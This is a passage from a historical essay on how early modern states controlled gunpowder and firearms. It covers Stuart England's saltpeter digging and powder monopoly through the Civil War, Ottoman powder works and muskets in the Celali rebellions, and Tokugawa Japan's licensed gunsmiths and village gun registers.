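Supply broke down mostly because the Crown did not pay its bills. Evelyn delivered for the first fifteen months of his 1621 contract and then sent nothing for the remaining twenty-one. In 1625 the king owed him £2,250. The saltpetermen went unpaid in turn, and in 1627 they refused for a time to renew their commissions. That year the government hurriedly bought 56 lasts of Dutch powder at nearly double Evelyn's price, and found that four pounds of it did less than three pounds of English. Later contracts called for 240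 lasts a year, but Evelyn delivered none in 1631 or 1633. This supports the view of Roberts and Parker that money limited what a ruler could do with gunpowder, since Charles I ran out of powder when he had no cash, despite his sole right to dig under his subjects' stables.

### Complaints in the 1620s and 1630s

The Crown wanted more saltpeter soon after the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. Nicholas Stephens, a saltpeterman in Oxfordshire, was so desperate to meet his quota that he let his workers dig up churches. His conduct was part of the background to the Petition of Right of 1628, in which Parliament tried to protect subjects against the royal prerogative.

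The best-known complaint came from Christopher Wren, a Wiltshire rector and the father of the architect. In about 1629, saltpetermen dug in his dovecote, which had stone walls twenty feet high, and shook it so badly that he had to buttress one side. They came back in March 1637 and undermined the foundations, and the north wall fell in. They refused to compensate him. Wren was an officer of the Order of the Garter and could take his case directly to the king. Few people had such connections, and the Crown nearly always took the saltpetermen's side.

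Some owners tried to get rid of the earth before the diggers arrived. In 1634 a saltpeterman sent the Admiralty a list of people in Oxfordshire and Warwickshire who had carted it away from their dovecotes, and warned that others would copy them. Saltpetermen even claimed that modern farming methods that hindered their work were acts of sedition.

The saltpetermen still did not produce enough saltpeter. Charles I struggled in the 1630s to reach a target of 288 tons a year, and Cressy finds that only imports could keep the royal mills fully at work. Between May and November 1637 the royal storehouse took in about 128 lasts of saltpeter, over a quarter of it from merchants. In 1641 the shortfall in English saltpeter was 89 lasts.

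### Whether the Crown meant to disarm anyone

The Crown made its controls much tighter in 1635, when it took over the sale of all gunpowder made in England. From November 1636 the only authorized makers were Samuel Cordwell and George Collins, at Chilworth in Surrey, and they could no longer sell to private customers. In 1637 the king banned imports and raised the price from twelve to eighteen pence a pound. Nobody could sell powder without a license from the master of the Ordnance.

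MPs later alleged that this was a plan to leave the counties defenseless. Morris thinks profit is the better explanation, since the Crown sold to retailers who could resell to anyone in England. The Crown paid the makers £75 a last and charged £180. Officials kept accounts of the income, eventually monthly. They also tried to sell the surplus abroad, sending six barrels to France in 1637 as an experiment, which a government trying to keep powder from foreigners would be unlikely to do.

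Official estimates of demand also suggest that the Crown had no plan to disarm the public. Militia law required many subjects to keep arms, and the counties drilled part-time soldiers known as trained bands. In 1637 officials expected England to need about 154 lasts of powder a year. They expected the trained bands to be the largest group of customers, taking 73 lasts, compared with 50 for merchants and about 31 for the Crown's own forces. An estimate of 1638 was much higher overall and still allotted the trained bands 94 lasts.

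The Crown did not control gunmaking in the same way either. Stewart's *The London Gunmakers and the Ordnance Office, 1590-1637* finds that almost any craftsman with a forge could make a crude musket, and that the Ordnance Office bought guns from blacksmiths, merchants and even a grocer. In 1572 Parliament considered a bill to have the Armorers' Company test and stamp all firearms, but most members feared that it would create a monopoly, raise prices and restrict gunmaking to a few Londoners. A bill of 1621 to standardize musket bores failed as well, partly because of the expense. The gunmakers got their own company only in 1637, and shoddy work by unskilled smiths was a major reason for the charter.

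Policy was different in Ireland. In 1625 Lord Carew, the master of the Ordnance, suggested looking for saltpeter there, although he noted that earlier governments had been careful to keep the Irish from learning how to make it. That caution was plainly a form of internal control over a population that the English government did not trust. It was hard to reconcile with the patent of 1589, which had licensed the Evelyns to dig in Ireland.

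High prices could still keep powder from poor people in England, whatever the king intended, but they also encouraged illegal manufacture. In 1640 a newsletter reported that people had been making powder secretly in Southwark, across the river from London, ever since the price went up. Illegal manufacture began earlier in Bristol. Judith Ufland's notes to *1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder* trace one family of Bristol makers back to 1603, when the authorities outlawed three of its members. In 1631 officials learned that William Baber and another maker had bartered with a saltpeterman for large quantities of the king's saltpeter and had moved it to Bristol at night in sacks and barrels. In 1637 the Privy Council told the mayor to find and suppress every powder works in the city.

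Legal customers also bought less. One supplier to merchant ships had bought £10,000 worth of powder in a year at twelvepence but refused to renew his license when the price was eighteen. By July 1640 the Crown owed Cordwell £4,000, and its commissioners wanted to cut the price to raise the money. By October the price was back to twelvepence.

### What Parliament did in 1641

Parliament had already exempted gunpowder and ordnance from the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which banned most exclusive rights to make or sell goods. In 1625 royal officials defended the powder monopoly on practical grounds. They argued that property owners would admit only diggers who worked for the king, and that competing buyers would push up the price of saltpeter and exhaust the ground. Carew added that the Crown could not safely free even powder makers who used foreign saltpeter, because it could not stop the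 saltpetermen from selling them English saltpeter as well. The record of the Bristol makers suggests that he was right.

By 1641 merchants and shipowners were petitioning against the monopoly, and Parliament abolished it that summer. The *Gunpowder Act 1640*, which takes its date from the year the session began, let anyone import gunpowder if they paid customs duties. It also let all the king's subjects make and sell gunpowder and import saltpeter and sulfur. Anyone who enforced a royal order to the contrary after 10 August 1641 faced severe penalties under a statute of Richard II's reign. In the preamble, Parliament blamed the old restrictions for high prices, ruined powder works and the capture of English ships by pirates.

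The act ended the Crown's monopoly of manufacture and sale but did not mention digging, so it neither confirmed nor abolished the saltpetermen's right to enter private property. In 1641 Ordnance officials could cite only royal proclamations and acts of state as authority for the digging. They said they were sure Parliament must have consented to it in the past, but no statute supported their claim.

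Four months later the Commons presented Charles with *The Grand Remonstrance, with the Petition accompanying it*, a long list of grievances against his government. In one of its many articles, they complained of the "vexation and oppression" of subjects by saltpetermen, clerks of the market, and purveyors, who requisitioned goods for the royal household. The powder monopoly had an article to itself, although Parliament had already ended it. There the Commons charged that the king had kept all the powder in the Tower and priced it beyond the reach of poorer people, so as to leave parts of the kingdom without defense. In the preceding article, they complained that the government had taken arms away from the trained bands of several counties.

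These charges are weak evidence of what Charles planned, though they are a good guide to what MPs feared or wanted the public to fear. The second part of the powder article accuses him of making an unlawful profit, which fits the Crown's accounts much better. If Charles wanted to sell as much overpriced powder as possible, he had little reason to disarm his customers.

### Powder in the Civil War

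When the Civil War began in 1642, Parliament had a large advantage in its control of gunpowder. On 12 January, months before the fighting, the House of Commons had moved to put a guard around the Tower and to let no supplies leave it without the approval of both Houses, and the Lords agreed. Parliament also controlled the powder mills in London, Portsmouth and Hull.

Parliament also held Chilworth. Cordwell, who had been the king's powder maker, now worked for Parliament and, Malden says, found it a better paymaster. The mills were far enough from London to be vulnerable to a Royalist raid, so in March 1644 a parliamentary committee told him to send powder to the Tower as soon as he had made it and to keep no more than seven tons of saltpeter on the premises.

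Charles had tried to confine authorized powder-making to Surrey, which was convenient for the Tower and easy to supervise, so when he lost London he lost the whole system. Something similar had happened to the Song when the Jin took Kaifeng. The skilled makers Charles could still reach were mostly people his officials had tried to put out of business. The Babers moved to Oxford, the Royalist capital, and delivered nearly 150 barrels of powder (about six lasts) there in the first half of 1643. Chilworth had delivered 240 lasts in 1639, about twenty times that rate.

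William Baber returned to Bristol by the spring of 1644. The king's commissioners then took over the Oxford works, which made only a fraction of the powder the army needed, and the Royalists depended on imports to keep fighting. The Crown still had not paid Baber in full when he petitioned Charles II. In the petition he said that he had also supplied powder at Worcester, Shrewsbury, Taunton and Exeter, that he had lost at least £1,500 in stock and materials, and that his creditors were hounding him.

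By October 1643 Parliament needed saltpetermen too, although MPs had denounced them less than two years earlier. It had given its own agents the power to dig in dovecotes, stables, outhouses and yards, but only between sunrise and sunset, which revived a rule from 1606.

It is hard to say how much the shortage of powder contributed to the Royalist defeat. Assessing Cressy's evidence, a reviewer in Reviews in History says only that the shortage "is likely to have played a role," and regrets that Cressy says so little about how armies used their powder during the war. The clearest case is probably the first battle of Newbury, in September 1643, when the king's army ran short of powder and withdrew overnight, leaving the road to London open to its opponents. But the Royalists fought on for almost three more years, so losing the mills was not fatal.

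Parliament also had London's money, most of the navy and, from 1644, a Scottish army. Their effect is hard to separate from that of powder, since the money paid Cordwell and the navy could intercept Royalist imports. The king's shortage of powder seems to have made his campaigns riskier and more expensive, but there is no good reason to think he would have won with full magazines and everything else unchanged.

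### After the war

Parliament's government kept using saltpetermen and imports during the 1650s, despite new proposals for central saltpeter works. It bought powder from several competing makers, and the quality was poor. In about 1656, inspectors tested 3,551 barrels from six makers or partnerships and found 1,604 bad. The makers blamed defective powder from Hamburg that the government had sent them to repair, but the inspectors concluded that some makers had cheated.

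Charles II restored the office of sole powder maker to the king in 1660, and the *Importing, etc., of Gunpowder, etc. Act 1685* again required a license to import powder. Digging for saltpeter did not recover in the same way, because the East India Company's imports from India, which exceeded 1,000 tons in some years of Charles II's reign, made it unnecessary.

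## The Ottoman Empire: state powder works and muskets in private hands

The Ottoman Empire stretched from Hungary to Egypt and Iraq, and several of its provinces had plenty of saltpeter. Faroqhi (2018), in *Making Things to Serve Sultans, Viziers and Army Commanders (1450-1800)*, finds that its armies needed no foreign gunpowder throughout the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Yet around 1600 the government was forbidding people to sell muskets to ordinary subjects and trying to collect the muskets they already had. It is not obvious why it had to do this if the sultan controlled the manufacture of weapons.

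### Powder works from Buda to Cairo

Powder was expensive to carry, so the government made it in many provinces. Gábor Ágoston's study of the powder works at Buda (now part of Budapest), *XVI. Yüzyılda Macaristan'da Osmanlı Barut Üretimi*, lists others at Istanbul, Gallipoli, Salonika, Izmir, Belgrade, Baghdad, Aleppo and Cairo. Buda mainly supplied the Ottoman forts that faced the Habsburgs. Some Egyptian powder went as far as Istanbul's arsenals. The capital had the main cannon foundry. According to the seventeenth-century traveler Evliya Çelebi, the workers there prayed at length because the casting was so dangerous.

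At the beginning of the 1570s, a powder works near Istanbul's old Hippodrome made about 8.5 tons a month, and another at Kâğıthane, beside a stream outside the city, made about 17. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Gunpowder Factories of Istanbul* takes these figures partly from Ágoston. At those rates the two works would have made about 305 tons in a full year, but mills often stopped in hot or wet weather. Kâğıthane made 354 tons between 1683 and 1685, around the time of the failed siege of Vienna. Ágoston puts Buda's output in the sixteenth century at 54 to 162 tons, presumably per year. By comparison, John Evelyn's 100 lasts a year in England came to about 109 tons.

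Faroqhi hesitates to call this a centralized industry. She describes smaller workshops that the central armory coordinated, and dates the first truly centralized powder works to the eighteenth century. Some workshops were still large. Evliya counted 200 workers and 100 bronze mortars at Kâğıthane.

At the Buda powder works, hot springs turned the wheels that drove the pestles. In 1567 the government sent a judge named Hamza to run the works, and two hours after the mills started, a section with eight mortars caught fire. The workers fled and agreed to return only for higher wages, paid monthly instead of every three months. Hamza blamed the size of the mortars, and the works switched to smaller ones. Within about a year, 82 men were working 41 mortars for 10 akçe (a small silver coin) a day, while a janissary, a soldier in the sultan's standing infantry, earned five to seven.

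The government in Istanbul owned the Buda works but often did not know what was happening there. In February 1570 the governor reported that he had sent 54 tons of powder to Belgrade and could send another 108. Officials in the capital asked for 162. A year later they were still trying to find out whether he had sent the powder, how much he had in store and how many mills were running. They also told him to double production. He blamed the rain for one missed delivery. In 1573 and 1574 the government sent several agents to get 162 tons to Istanbul for the fleet. The powder was to go down the Danube by boat, to the Black Sea port of Varna by cart, and then on to Istanbul by ship.

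In May 1578 lightning struck a tower full of powder at Buda, and the explosion threw cannon into the Danube. Officials had told the governor, Sokollu Mustafa Pasha, to spread his powder among several forts instead of keeping it in one place. Estimates of the dead range from 1,200 to 6,000, but Ágoston thinks the highest ones are exaggerated. At the end of the year the sultan had the governor strangled on the charge that he was responsible for the explosion, although the enemies of his uncle, the grand vizier, also wanted the governor removed.

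### Saltpeter villages

Hungary had some of the richest saltpeter districts in Europe. Provincial governors had to report to Istanbul any new source they found and any village they learned had made saltpeter under the Hungarian kings. The government then tried to put the village under the treasury. In return for saltpeter, the government exempted the villagers from certain taxes, especially the extra levies known as *avarız*. If a cavalryman received the village's revenue in exchange for military service, the sultan took the village into his own estates and gave the cavalryman a less profitable village.

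The system could produce a lot of saltpeter. Dervish, the saltpeter expert for the district of Csanád, obtained roughly 150 tons in three years and five months, enough for some 60 tons of powder a year. Elsewhere, from the late sixteenth century, descendants of cavalrymen who no longer served in the field could keep their families' privileges by supplying saltpeter.

The government also banned private sales. On 19 September 1568, after learning that people around Belgrade were selling saltpeter to merchants, it ordered the local governor and judge to prevent sales to anyone but the state, confiscate any saltpeter they found from then on, and punish the owners. Controlling domestic sales also helped keep saltpeter from foreign buyers. The Ottomans prohibited its export and reportedly asked the Mughal rulers of India to turn away Christian buyers.

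Enforcement was difficult because the state paid so little for saltpeter. In 1558–59 the treasury at Buda paid about 4.5 akçe per okka (1.2 kilograms). In 1570 Hungarian merchants offered to sell the Ottomans at least 400 to 500 kantars a year, more than 20 tons, at 12.5 akçe per okka. Prices may have risen in between, but the gap was wide enough to tempt a villager to hold some saltpeter back for a merchant. The Hungarian authorities also paid less than the market price and had the same problem. In 1596 their diet made it a capital crime to smuggle saltpeter to the enemy.

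Saltpeter was also cheap to make, as noted in an official Hungarian record from 1522. A household that made a few pounds for itself was much harder to catch than a village that produced it in bulk.

### The contractors of Niğde

Askin (2025), in *Saltpeter Contracts and Rival Contractors in the 18th-Century Niğde, 1696–1774*, finds that by the eighteenth century the Imperial Gunpowder Mill in Istanbul put up less than 20 percent of the money for saltpeter around Niğde, a major district in central Anatolia. Wealthy contractors put up the rest. Historians had previously described the mill as giving money to its officials, who went out and bought saltpeter on the spot. The government also banned saltpeter imports, and in these accounts the ban and the official purchases left merchants little room to build up capital.

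Peasants, some of them in bondage, scraped up nitrate-rich earth and sold it to the contractors for very little. The contractors' men stored it in cellars and took it to local mills for refining. Each mill owner signed a debt contract acknowledging the earth and cash he had received and promising to sell his saltpeter to the contractor at a fixed price. He began in debt and could not legally hold out for a better offer. Contractors made large profits this way, but they also competed fiercely for contracts and tried to exhaust one another's resources.

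Niğde was not quite a monopoly farm, because the contractors were rivals. The state set the overall rules and was the main customer, but the contractors controlled the saltpeter until they delivered it. The import ban probably strengthened their position, because the mill could not buy foreign saltpeter when they asked too much. The debt contracts may also have kept saltpeter off the open market more effectively than the order of 1568 had around Belgrade. A contractor who had already paid for the earth had good reason to notice if some of it went missing, much like the licensed merchants of Nanbu in China.

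Askin's evidence shows that the empire could supply itself with saltpeter while the state financed only a small part of the trade. But the evidence begins in 1696, so it cannot show who was paying for saltpeter a century earlier, when muskets were spreading through the countryside.

### Muskets and the Celali rebellions

The Celali rebellions were a long series of risings and bandit campaigns that devastated Anatolia around 1600. Muskets were only one cause. Chiang's *Muskets Made the Ottoman State* also cites poor harvests in a colder climate, inflation, a debased coinage and wartime taxes that became permanent. After the battle of Mezőkeresztes in 1596, a commander inspected the army at Belgrade and took the estates of many cavalrymen who failed to appear. Many of these men became bandits, according to Çelik (2023), in *Yeniçağda Osmanlı Piyadelerinin Askeri Potansiyeli*.

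Muskets made it much easier for a villager to fight. Çelik compares them with the bow, the traditional weapon of Ottoman cavalry, which took years to master. An Ottoman archery manual of 1836 had beginners draw a light practice bow 66 times a day and work up to 500 or more. A villager could learn to fire a musket quickly, without unusual strength. The musket therefore removed much of the advantage that trained archers had over peasants, which is relevant to the argument that skill decides who holds armed power.

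The state itself taught many villagers to fight. It needed more infantry against the Habsburgs, and the janissaries were becoming unreliable, so it hired musketeers from the countryside, known as *sekban*, *sarıca* or *levend*, for single campaigns. Halil İnalcık argued in a 1975 essay, which Chiang quotes, that the trouble began when their contracts ended. A company of sekban usually stayed together under its captain and looked for work with a provincial governor. If it found none, it moved through the countryside taking money and food from undefended villages. Government troops then hunted its members as Celalis.

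İnalcık thought the disorders kept returning because every war made the sultan hire musketeers again. The government also encouraged governors to recruit as many sekban as they could for their own households. It then dismissed governors who taxed their provinces heavily to pay these men, and some of those governors joined the rebels with their soldiers. It is unclear how many sekban became rebels. Çelik presents a similar account, but as a set of propositions for debate.

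Around 1600 the government repeatedly banned the sale of muskets to the *reaya*, the taxpaying subjects who were neither soldiers nor officials. It also ran well-publicized campaigns to collect the muskets already in circulation. Faroqhi doubts that either measure did much, because muskets were easy to hide and the army kept hiring irregulars who had to own one. She gives no count of the guns collected. In many regions men were later expected to have a firearm, which suggests that the searches did not succeed.

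### Where the guns and powder came from

Village and town gunsmiths were the most likely source of the guns. Chiang, citing Ágoston's book *Guns for the Sultan*, writes that the Ottomans declared the firearms and munitions industries state monopolies. Faroqhi finds that private craftsmen typically made the handguns and that officials had very little control over them, for reasons she considers unclear. The two accounts are compatible if the monopoly was effective for cannon and much weaker for muskets. Officials could watch the large furnaces and much of the metal that a cannon foundry needed, whereas a gunsmith could work in an ordinary shop, as in England.

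Evidence about these gunsmiths is thin because the bureaucracy had so little to do with them. Faroqhi relies heavily on surviving guns, some of which carry the maker's name and a date. The ornate guns of the Bay of Kotor, on the Adriatic coast, are well known but are recorded only from the late seventeenth century, decades after the bans. Owners are also more likely to have kept a decorated gun than a plain one. The surviving guns prove that private workshops existed and did good work, but they cannot show how many cheap muskets these workshops sold to peasants.

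Imports seem to have mattered less. Balkan gunsmiths had close links with the Venetian town of Brescia, and some owners fitted their guns with European locks, the mechanisms that fire the charge. But Europeans also bought Ottoman barrels, which were less likely to burst because smiths made them by coiling sheets of metal into a spiral. Because its own smiths made such good barrels, the empire did not depend on smugglers for muskets.

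Direct evidence that muskets leaked from state arsenals is harder to find. Soldiers who took their weapons with them may have been a bigger problem than theft. Selim II (r. 1566–1574) sent growing numbers of janissaries to keep order in the countryside, where they acquired land and businesses, and most later refused to return. Governors were also a risk because they oversaw saltpeter production in their provinces. Those who joined the Celalis would have known where to find saltpeter and who could make powder from it.

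State recruitment was probably the main reason so many men wanted muskets. The state did not issue weapons to the irregulars it hired, so Faroqhi concludes that the men must have bought theirs from private gunsmiths. According to Çelik, the state also looked for recruits who already knew how to shoot, so a young man hoping to earn a soldier's pay had reason to get a musket and practice first. Leaving the men to buy their own muskets was cheaper for the state, but they took the guns home after the campaign. The state could have demanded back muskets issued from its arsenals.

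This largely explains why a government with its own powder works still needed to control who possessed firearms. It controlled the production of cannon tightly, powder incompletely and muskets very weakly. Closing down the gunsmiths would have disarmed the men it wanted to hire for the next war. Its only remaining option was to let people make muskets and try to decide who could keep them, which required officials to distinguish future soldiers from future bandits, although they were often the same men.

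There is little sign that control of powder limited the rebels, though it did limit the Royalists in the English Civil War. Private powder mills operated even in Istanbul, where they made explosives for fireworks among other things, although officials often tried to stop them. Saltpeter reached merchants despite the ban. A company of sekban that lived by threatening villages also needed little powder. Large rebel armies needed more, but without some record of their supplies it is impossible to say how much the state's control of powder affected them.

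### Powder and capital in the eighteenth century

Private muskets had little to do with the later failure of the Ottoman supply system. Faroqhi finds that until about 1750 the Ottomans supplied their armies with weapons and food better than the Russians did. The war with Russia from 1768 to 1774 was much harder on the workshops. Drawing on the historian Mehmet Genç, she explains that officials placed most of their demands on the more prosperous workshops because a few large producers were easier to deal with than many small ones, and because officials could say they were protecting the poor. This took capital from the businesses best able to expand, and the shortage became dire during and after the war.

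Faroqhi does not think this accounts for the Ottoman defeats. She cites another view, that the army relied on troops little better than militia, who could not stand up to massed artillery. She also cannot explain how the supply system held out for as long as it did if the wars ruined the leading workshops. Many producers must therefore have survived.

The Ottoman state was particularly weak at making powder. After an explosion in 1698 destroyed 425 houses in Istanbul, the government moved its main powder works to Bakırköy, outside the city, where production began in 1701. During the eighteenth century the new works made between 85 and 169 tons a year, less than the two Istanbul mills could have made in a full year in the early 1570s. The horse-driven machinery ground the ingredients unevenly and raised the cost. The payroll listed 366 workers, but the works never had that many.

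Mahmud Raif Efendi, an official under the reforming sultan Selim III, wrote that after 1768 the powder from Istanbul, Salonika and Gallipoli looked like mud and was fit only for festivals. He added that the government had to buy powder abroad, and that most of that was unusable too. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was defending Selim's reforms. He also claimed that the empire later exported powder from its new mill, which İstanbul Tarihi says never happened. But Faroqhi confirms that the Ottomans were importing powder in the late eighteenth century, from as far away as Sweden.

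In 1793 Selim put all the powder works under a single ministry, partly to stop officials from using their one-year appointments to enrich themselves. A new mill with water power and European equipment opened at Azadlu in 1796. Its supposed output was 564 tons a year. The powder was much better, but the mill made less of it than the government wanted.

According to Ayduz's review of *Guns for the Sultan*, Ágoston argues that political and military leaders decided whether the Ottomans adopted firearms and that religion had very little to do with it. He rejects the view of some historians that Islamic conservatism caused the Ottomans' military problems by making them reluctant to borrow from Europe. The Ottomans kept adopting European military technology well after the sixteenth century, and their own powder production met the empire's needs until the middle of the eighteenth. Ágoston attributes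 the later European victories mainly to better drill, command and administration.

French and Ottoman makers used identical proportions of saltpeter, charcoal and sulfur in the late seventeenth century, which supports Chiang's argument. Some religious scholars also helped with the later reforms, including Gelenbevi İsmail Efendi, who taught European-style mathematics at the naval engineering school that opened in 1775. There was resistance to new weapons, and the janissaries blocked the adoption of the bayonet, but Chiang traces this to their interests as a corps, since bayonets would have forced them to change how they trained.

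## Tokugawa Japan: licensed gunsmiths and guns in the villages

The Ottoman government kept hiring villagers with muskets because it kept fighting wars. Japan's rulers had no such need after 1615, when Tokugawa Ieyasu destroyed his last rivals at Osaka. His family governed as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868, but shared power with regional lords who had their own territories, called domains, and their own warriors. The shoguns had more to fear from armed lords than from armed peasants, so they aimed their controls on gunmaking mainly at the lords.

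Portuguese traders brought matchlocks to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The armies of Japan's civil wars soon had thousands of them, and some of their gunpowder contained saltpeter smuggled from China. Kunitomo, a village near Lake Biwa, and Sakai, a merchant port next to Osaka, came to dominate gunmaking.

### The shogun's smiths at Kunitomo

The best-known account of the controls in English is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. The blogger lupusyonderboy summarizes it in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and powder to move to Nagahama, the town nearest Kunitomo, and to get its approval before filling any order. A commissioner of guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's own. The shogun paid the smiths even when they had no work.

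The Japanese documents are harder to trust. *The Arrival of Guns and Their Spread around Kunitomo*, a student thesis (Murase, 2017), quotes a letter dated 1608 that survives only in a copy two leading smiths submitted in 1812. In the letter, one of Ieyasu's officials complains that the Kunitomo smiths are working in other provinces although he has forbidden it. He orders them home to finish the shogun's guns, promises them an income and threatens to punish anyone who disobeys. Murase thinks someone composed the letter to justify the power of the four families who ran the village, since it assumes an arrangement that dates from 1633 at the earliest. The 1607 order that Perrin describes may come from the same village tradition.

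After the Osaka campaign, the shogunate gave the village a stipend of 174 koku of rice (a koku was roughly what one person ate in a year). The village heads took 90 of it, which left the ordinary smiths very little, and the village offered to give up the stipend in return for orders. The shogunate agreed to buy 580 koku worth of guns a year. The smiths were now contractors with one main customer, whose orders fell from 501 gold ryō in 1672 to 300 and then 200. By Perrin's figures, the shogunate alternated in the 1670s between buying 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century the numbers were 35 and 250, averaging about 140 guns a year. Some smiths took up metal inlay and fireworks to make a living.

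In 1811 the neighboring domain of Hikone ordered a heavy gun directly from a talented Kunitomo smith named Ikkansai. The village heads complained that bypassing them broke a rule Ieyasu had made, and took the case to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. Hikone retaliated by barring the smiths from its territory, through which much of their iron came. The court eventually ruled that the heads had lived off their privileges and let the village decline, and it jailed one of them and his son. The shogunate's officials thus refused to make every order pass through the village heads.

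Lords could also hire the smiths away, so it was much harder for the shogunate to keep the skill in one village than to cut its own orders. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text for visitors published by the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, describes how the lord of Sendai, a rich domain in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade. He then set up a hidden works in his own territory that made guns until the nineteenth century. According to Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Kunitomo (国友)*, lords throughout the country invited Kunitomo smiths, and many of them moved.

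### What Sakai could still sell

Sakai's smiths took orders from lords all over Japan and sold guns from their shops, but they had to report both. *Sakai's Blade Smiths and Gunsmiths* (Yabuta 2023) describes an agreement the smiths signed in 1696. They had to tell the town magistrate at once about any order for a gun that fired a ball of 10 monme (38 grams) or more. They reported smaller guns once a month, and at the end of the year they submitted a ledger of all orders, shop sales and repairs.

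The trade was already declining. Orders fell from the 1650s to the 1690s, when 70 to 100 workshops shared orders for fewer than 500 guns a year. Yabuta remarks that these figures suit the title of Perrin's book, *Giving Up the Gun*. A partial record for 1708 to 1742 shows new guns in only four years, in batches of 40 or 50. The smiths lived by repairing old guns, including 349 sent by the Takatori domain.

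In 1743 the shogun's chief officer in Osaka heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns from two Sakai smiths. The magistrate summoned both men and found that their orders were to repair 250 guns. From then on, smiths had to report any order of 50 guns or more in writing. The shogunate was using the gunsmiths as informants on the lords, so it needed accurate reports from them but did not need to ban sales.

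Three years later the authorities gave Sakai permission to make hunting guns for peasants and approved a new site nearby for making powder. Each entry in an order book kept by the Inoue family of gunsmiths gives the number of guns, the weight of the ball, the length of the barrel and the customer's name, with peasants entered under the lord whose land they lived on. *The Gun Report Book of 1752* (Yabuta, 2024) tabulates orders for 758 guns between 1752 and 1758, about 150 of them for peasants. Many of the warriors' orders were for repairs, so peasants accounted for roughly a third of the new guns.

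### Perrin's claim and the village counts

Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, shows how widely this story spread. Gun-control advocates cite it as a success, and the American gun-rights advocate David Kopel cites it as the work of a dictatorship. Enomoto contrasts the story with the research of Japanese historians, including Fujiki Hisashi and Takei Kōichi, who reject Perrin's claim outright because it does not fit the archives.

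In the Sword Hunt of 1588, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan before the Tokugawa took power, ordered peasants to give up their weapons. The first article of his order listed firearms along with swords, bows and spears. But the second article mentioned only swords, and other orders of the time let peasants keep guns for shooting boar, deer and other pests. Fujiki and Takei conclude that the main aim was to stop peasants from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior.

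Local counts show how many guns remained:

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Parts of Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | more than 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Shiiba, a mountain district | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba | 1836 | 586 | |

The rise at Kumamoto may partly reflect better counting. All these figures are still probably too low, because people had more reason to hide a gun than to report one that didn't exist. Samurai Archives gives a national estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any time. That estimate is based on the number of warriors, so it could badly undercount guns in the villages.

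Events after the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38 are even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. Some 14,000 peasants rose against their lords in the southwest, and the shogunate sent about 120,000 men to put them down. The lord of Karatsu then confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor gave the guns back in 1639.

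Warriors did not despise guns either. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, finds guns in New Year celebrations, weddings, funerals and the lords' processions to Edo. When the shogun's young heir visited a shrine in 1642, his escort carried ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. Lauro accepts that gun output and technology declined under the Tokugawa, but finds that manufacture continued and the shogun's arsenals kept filling with guns.

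### Registers and licenses

A peasant's gun nominally belonged to his domain, which kept a detailed register, but the village handled day-to-day control. Enomoto cites one man who asked to keep using his gun for another year. The village judged him selfish and gave the gun to someone it trusted more. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using, and they had to report to the domain when they wanted to repair or replace one.

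The historian David Howell argues that villagers in the region around Edo saw guns as farm tools for most of the period. Farmers used them to scare or kill animals that damaged crops, but not against people. This helps explain why officials tolerated so many guns, since a village that lost its crop to wild boar could not pay its taxes.

Many guns were missing from the registers. Inspectors who searched the region for unregistered guns in the late 1830s found some in 498 villages, mostly in the mountains. Officials in one village, Sanbagawa, counted 94 guns a week before the inspection, then counted again and found six more.

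### Why protesters left their guns at home

Peasants protested often under the Tokugawa, usually to get their taxes reduced. They sometimes brought guns and fired them as signals, but with few exceptions, such as Amakusa, they did not shoot at anyone.

Limits on manufacture cannot explain this, because the villages already had the guns. Registration probably helped, since officials could trace a licensed gun to its holder, but it could not restrain the owners of hidden ones. A shortage of powder might have kept a revolt from lasting, but anyone with enough powder to fire a signal or kill a boar had enough to shoot a tax official. Without figures for the powder villages held, it is impossible to say how long they could have fought.

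Fear of punishment was a stronger restraint. In 1610 the shogunate forbade peasants to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, and threatened to kill everyone in any village that did. Enomoto cites records of villages that had hundreds of weapons but held back from using them because they feared the government's response.

Lords also avoided shooting at peasants, and Fujiki and Takei infer an informal agreement that neither side would fire on the other. A lord who shot his own peasants risked losing his legitimacy with them. By the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate also generally prohibited lords from using guns against peasants unless the peasants had used them first. This gave protesters a good reason not to shoot first, regardless of any informal agreement. Villagers also had less need of weapons to defend themselves, because the domains now dealt with bandits and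 hostile neighbors.

That last condition weakened in the nineteenth century, as more people lost their land and some turned to crime. Howell finds that from the 1840s people around Edo came to see guns unequivocally as weapons, as villagers grew anxious about masterless warriors and unregistered drifters. In 1864, when officials called for armed men, Sanbagawa promised two hunters and twelve licensed farmers. Many of these villages had owned guns for generations, so the breakdown of order did more than any new supply to change how people used them. But Sakai's output was also rising then and may have contributed.

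### Astroth's case that the limits halted innovation

Most of Perrin's critics think that peace, rather than government policy, caused the decline in gunmaking. Peter Lorge writes that peace made guns irrelevant, and Conrad Totman writes that they went out of style when the wars ended. Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, defends Perrin and argues that government controls caused the low demand. In his account, the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns in the seventeenth century and kept the lords from getting them at home or abroad. Once the lords had no access to guns, he says, the shogunate had no need to make any itself.

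Ikkansai's air gun is good evidence for Astroth's argument, because the shogunate stopped a capable maker who had willing customers. In 1818 he repaired a Dutch air gun that other craftsmen had failed to fix, and the next year he built an improved version. The lord who had ordered it wanted to avoid publicity in case the government banned the weapon, which it did in 1820. Ikkansai had made only 14 by the time he went home to Kunitomo.

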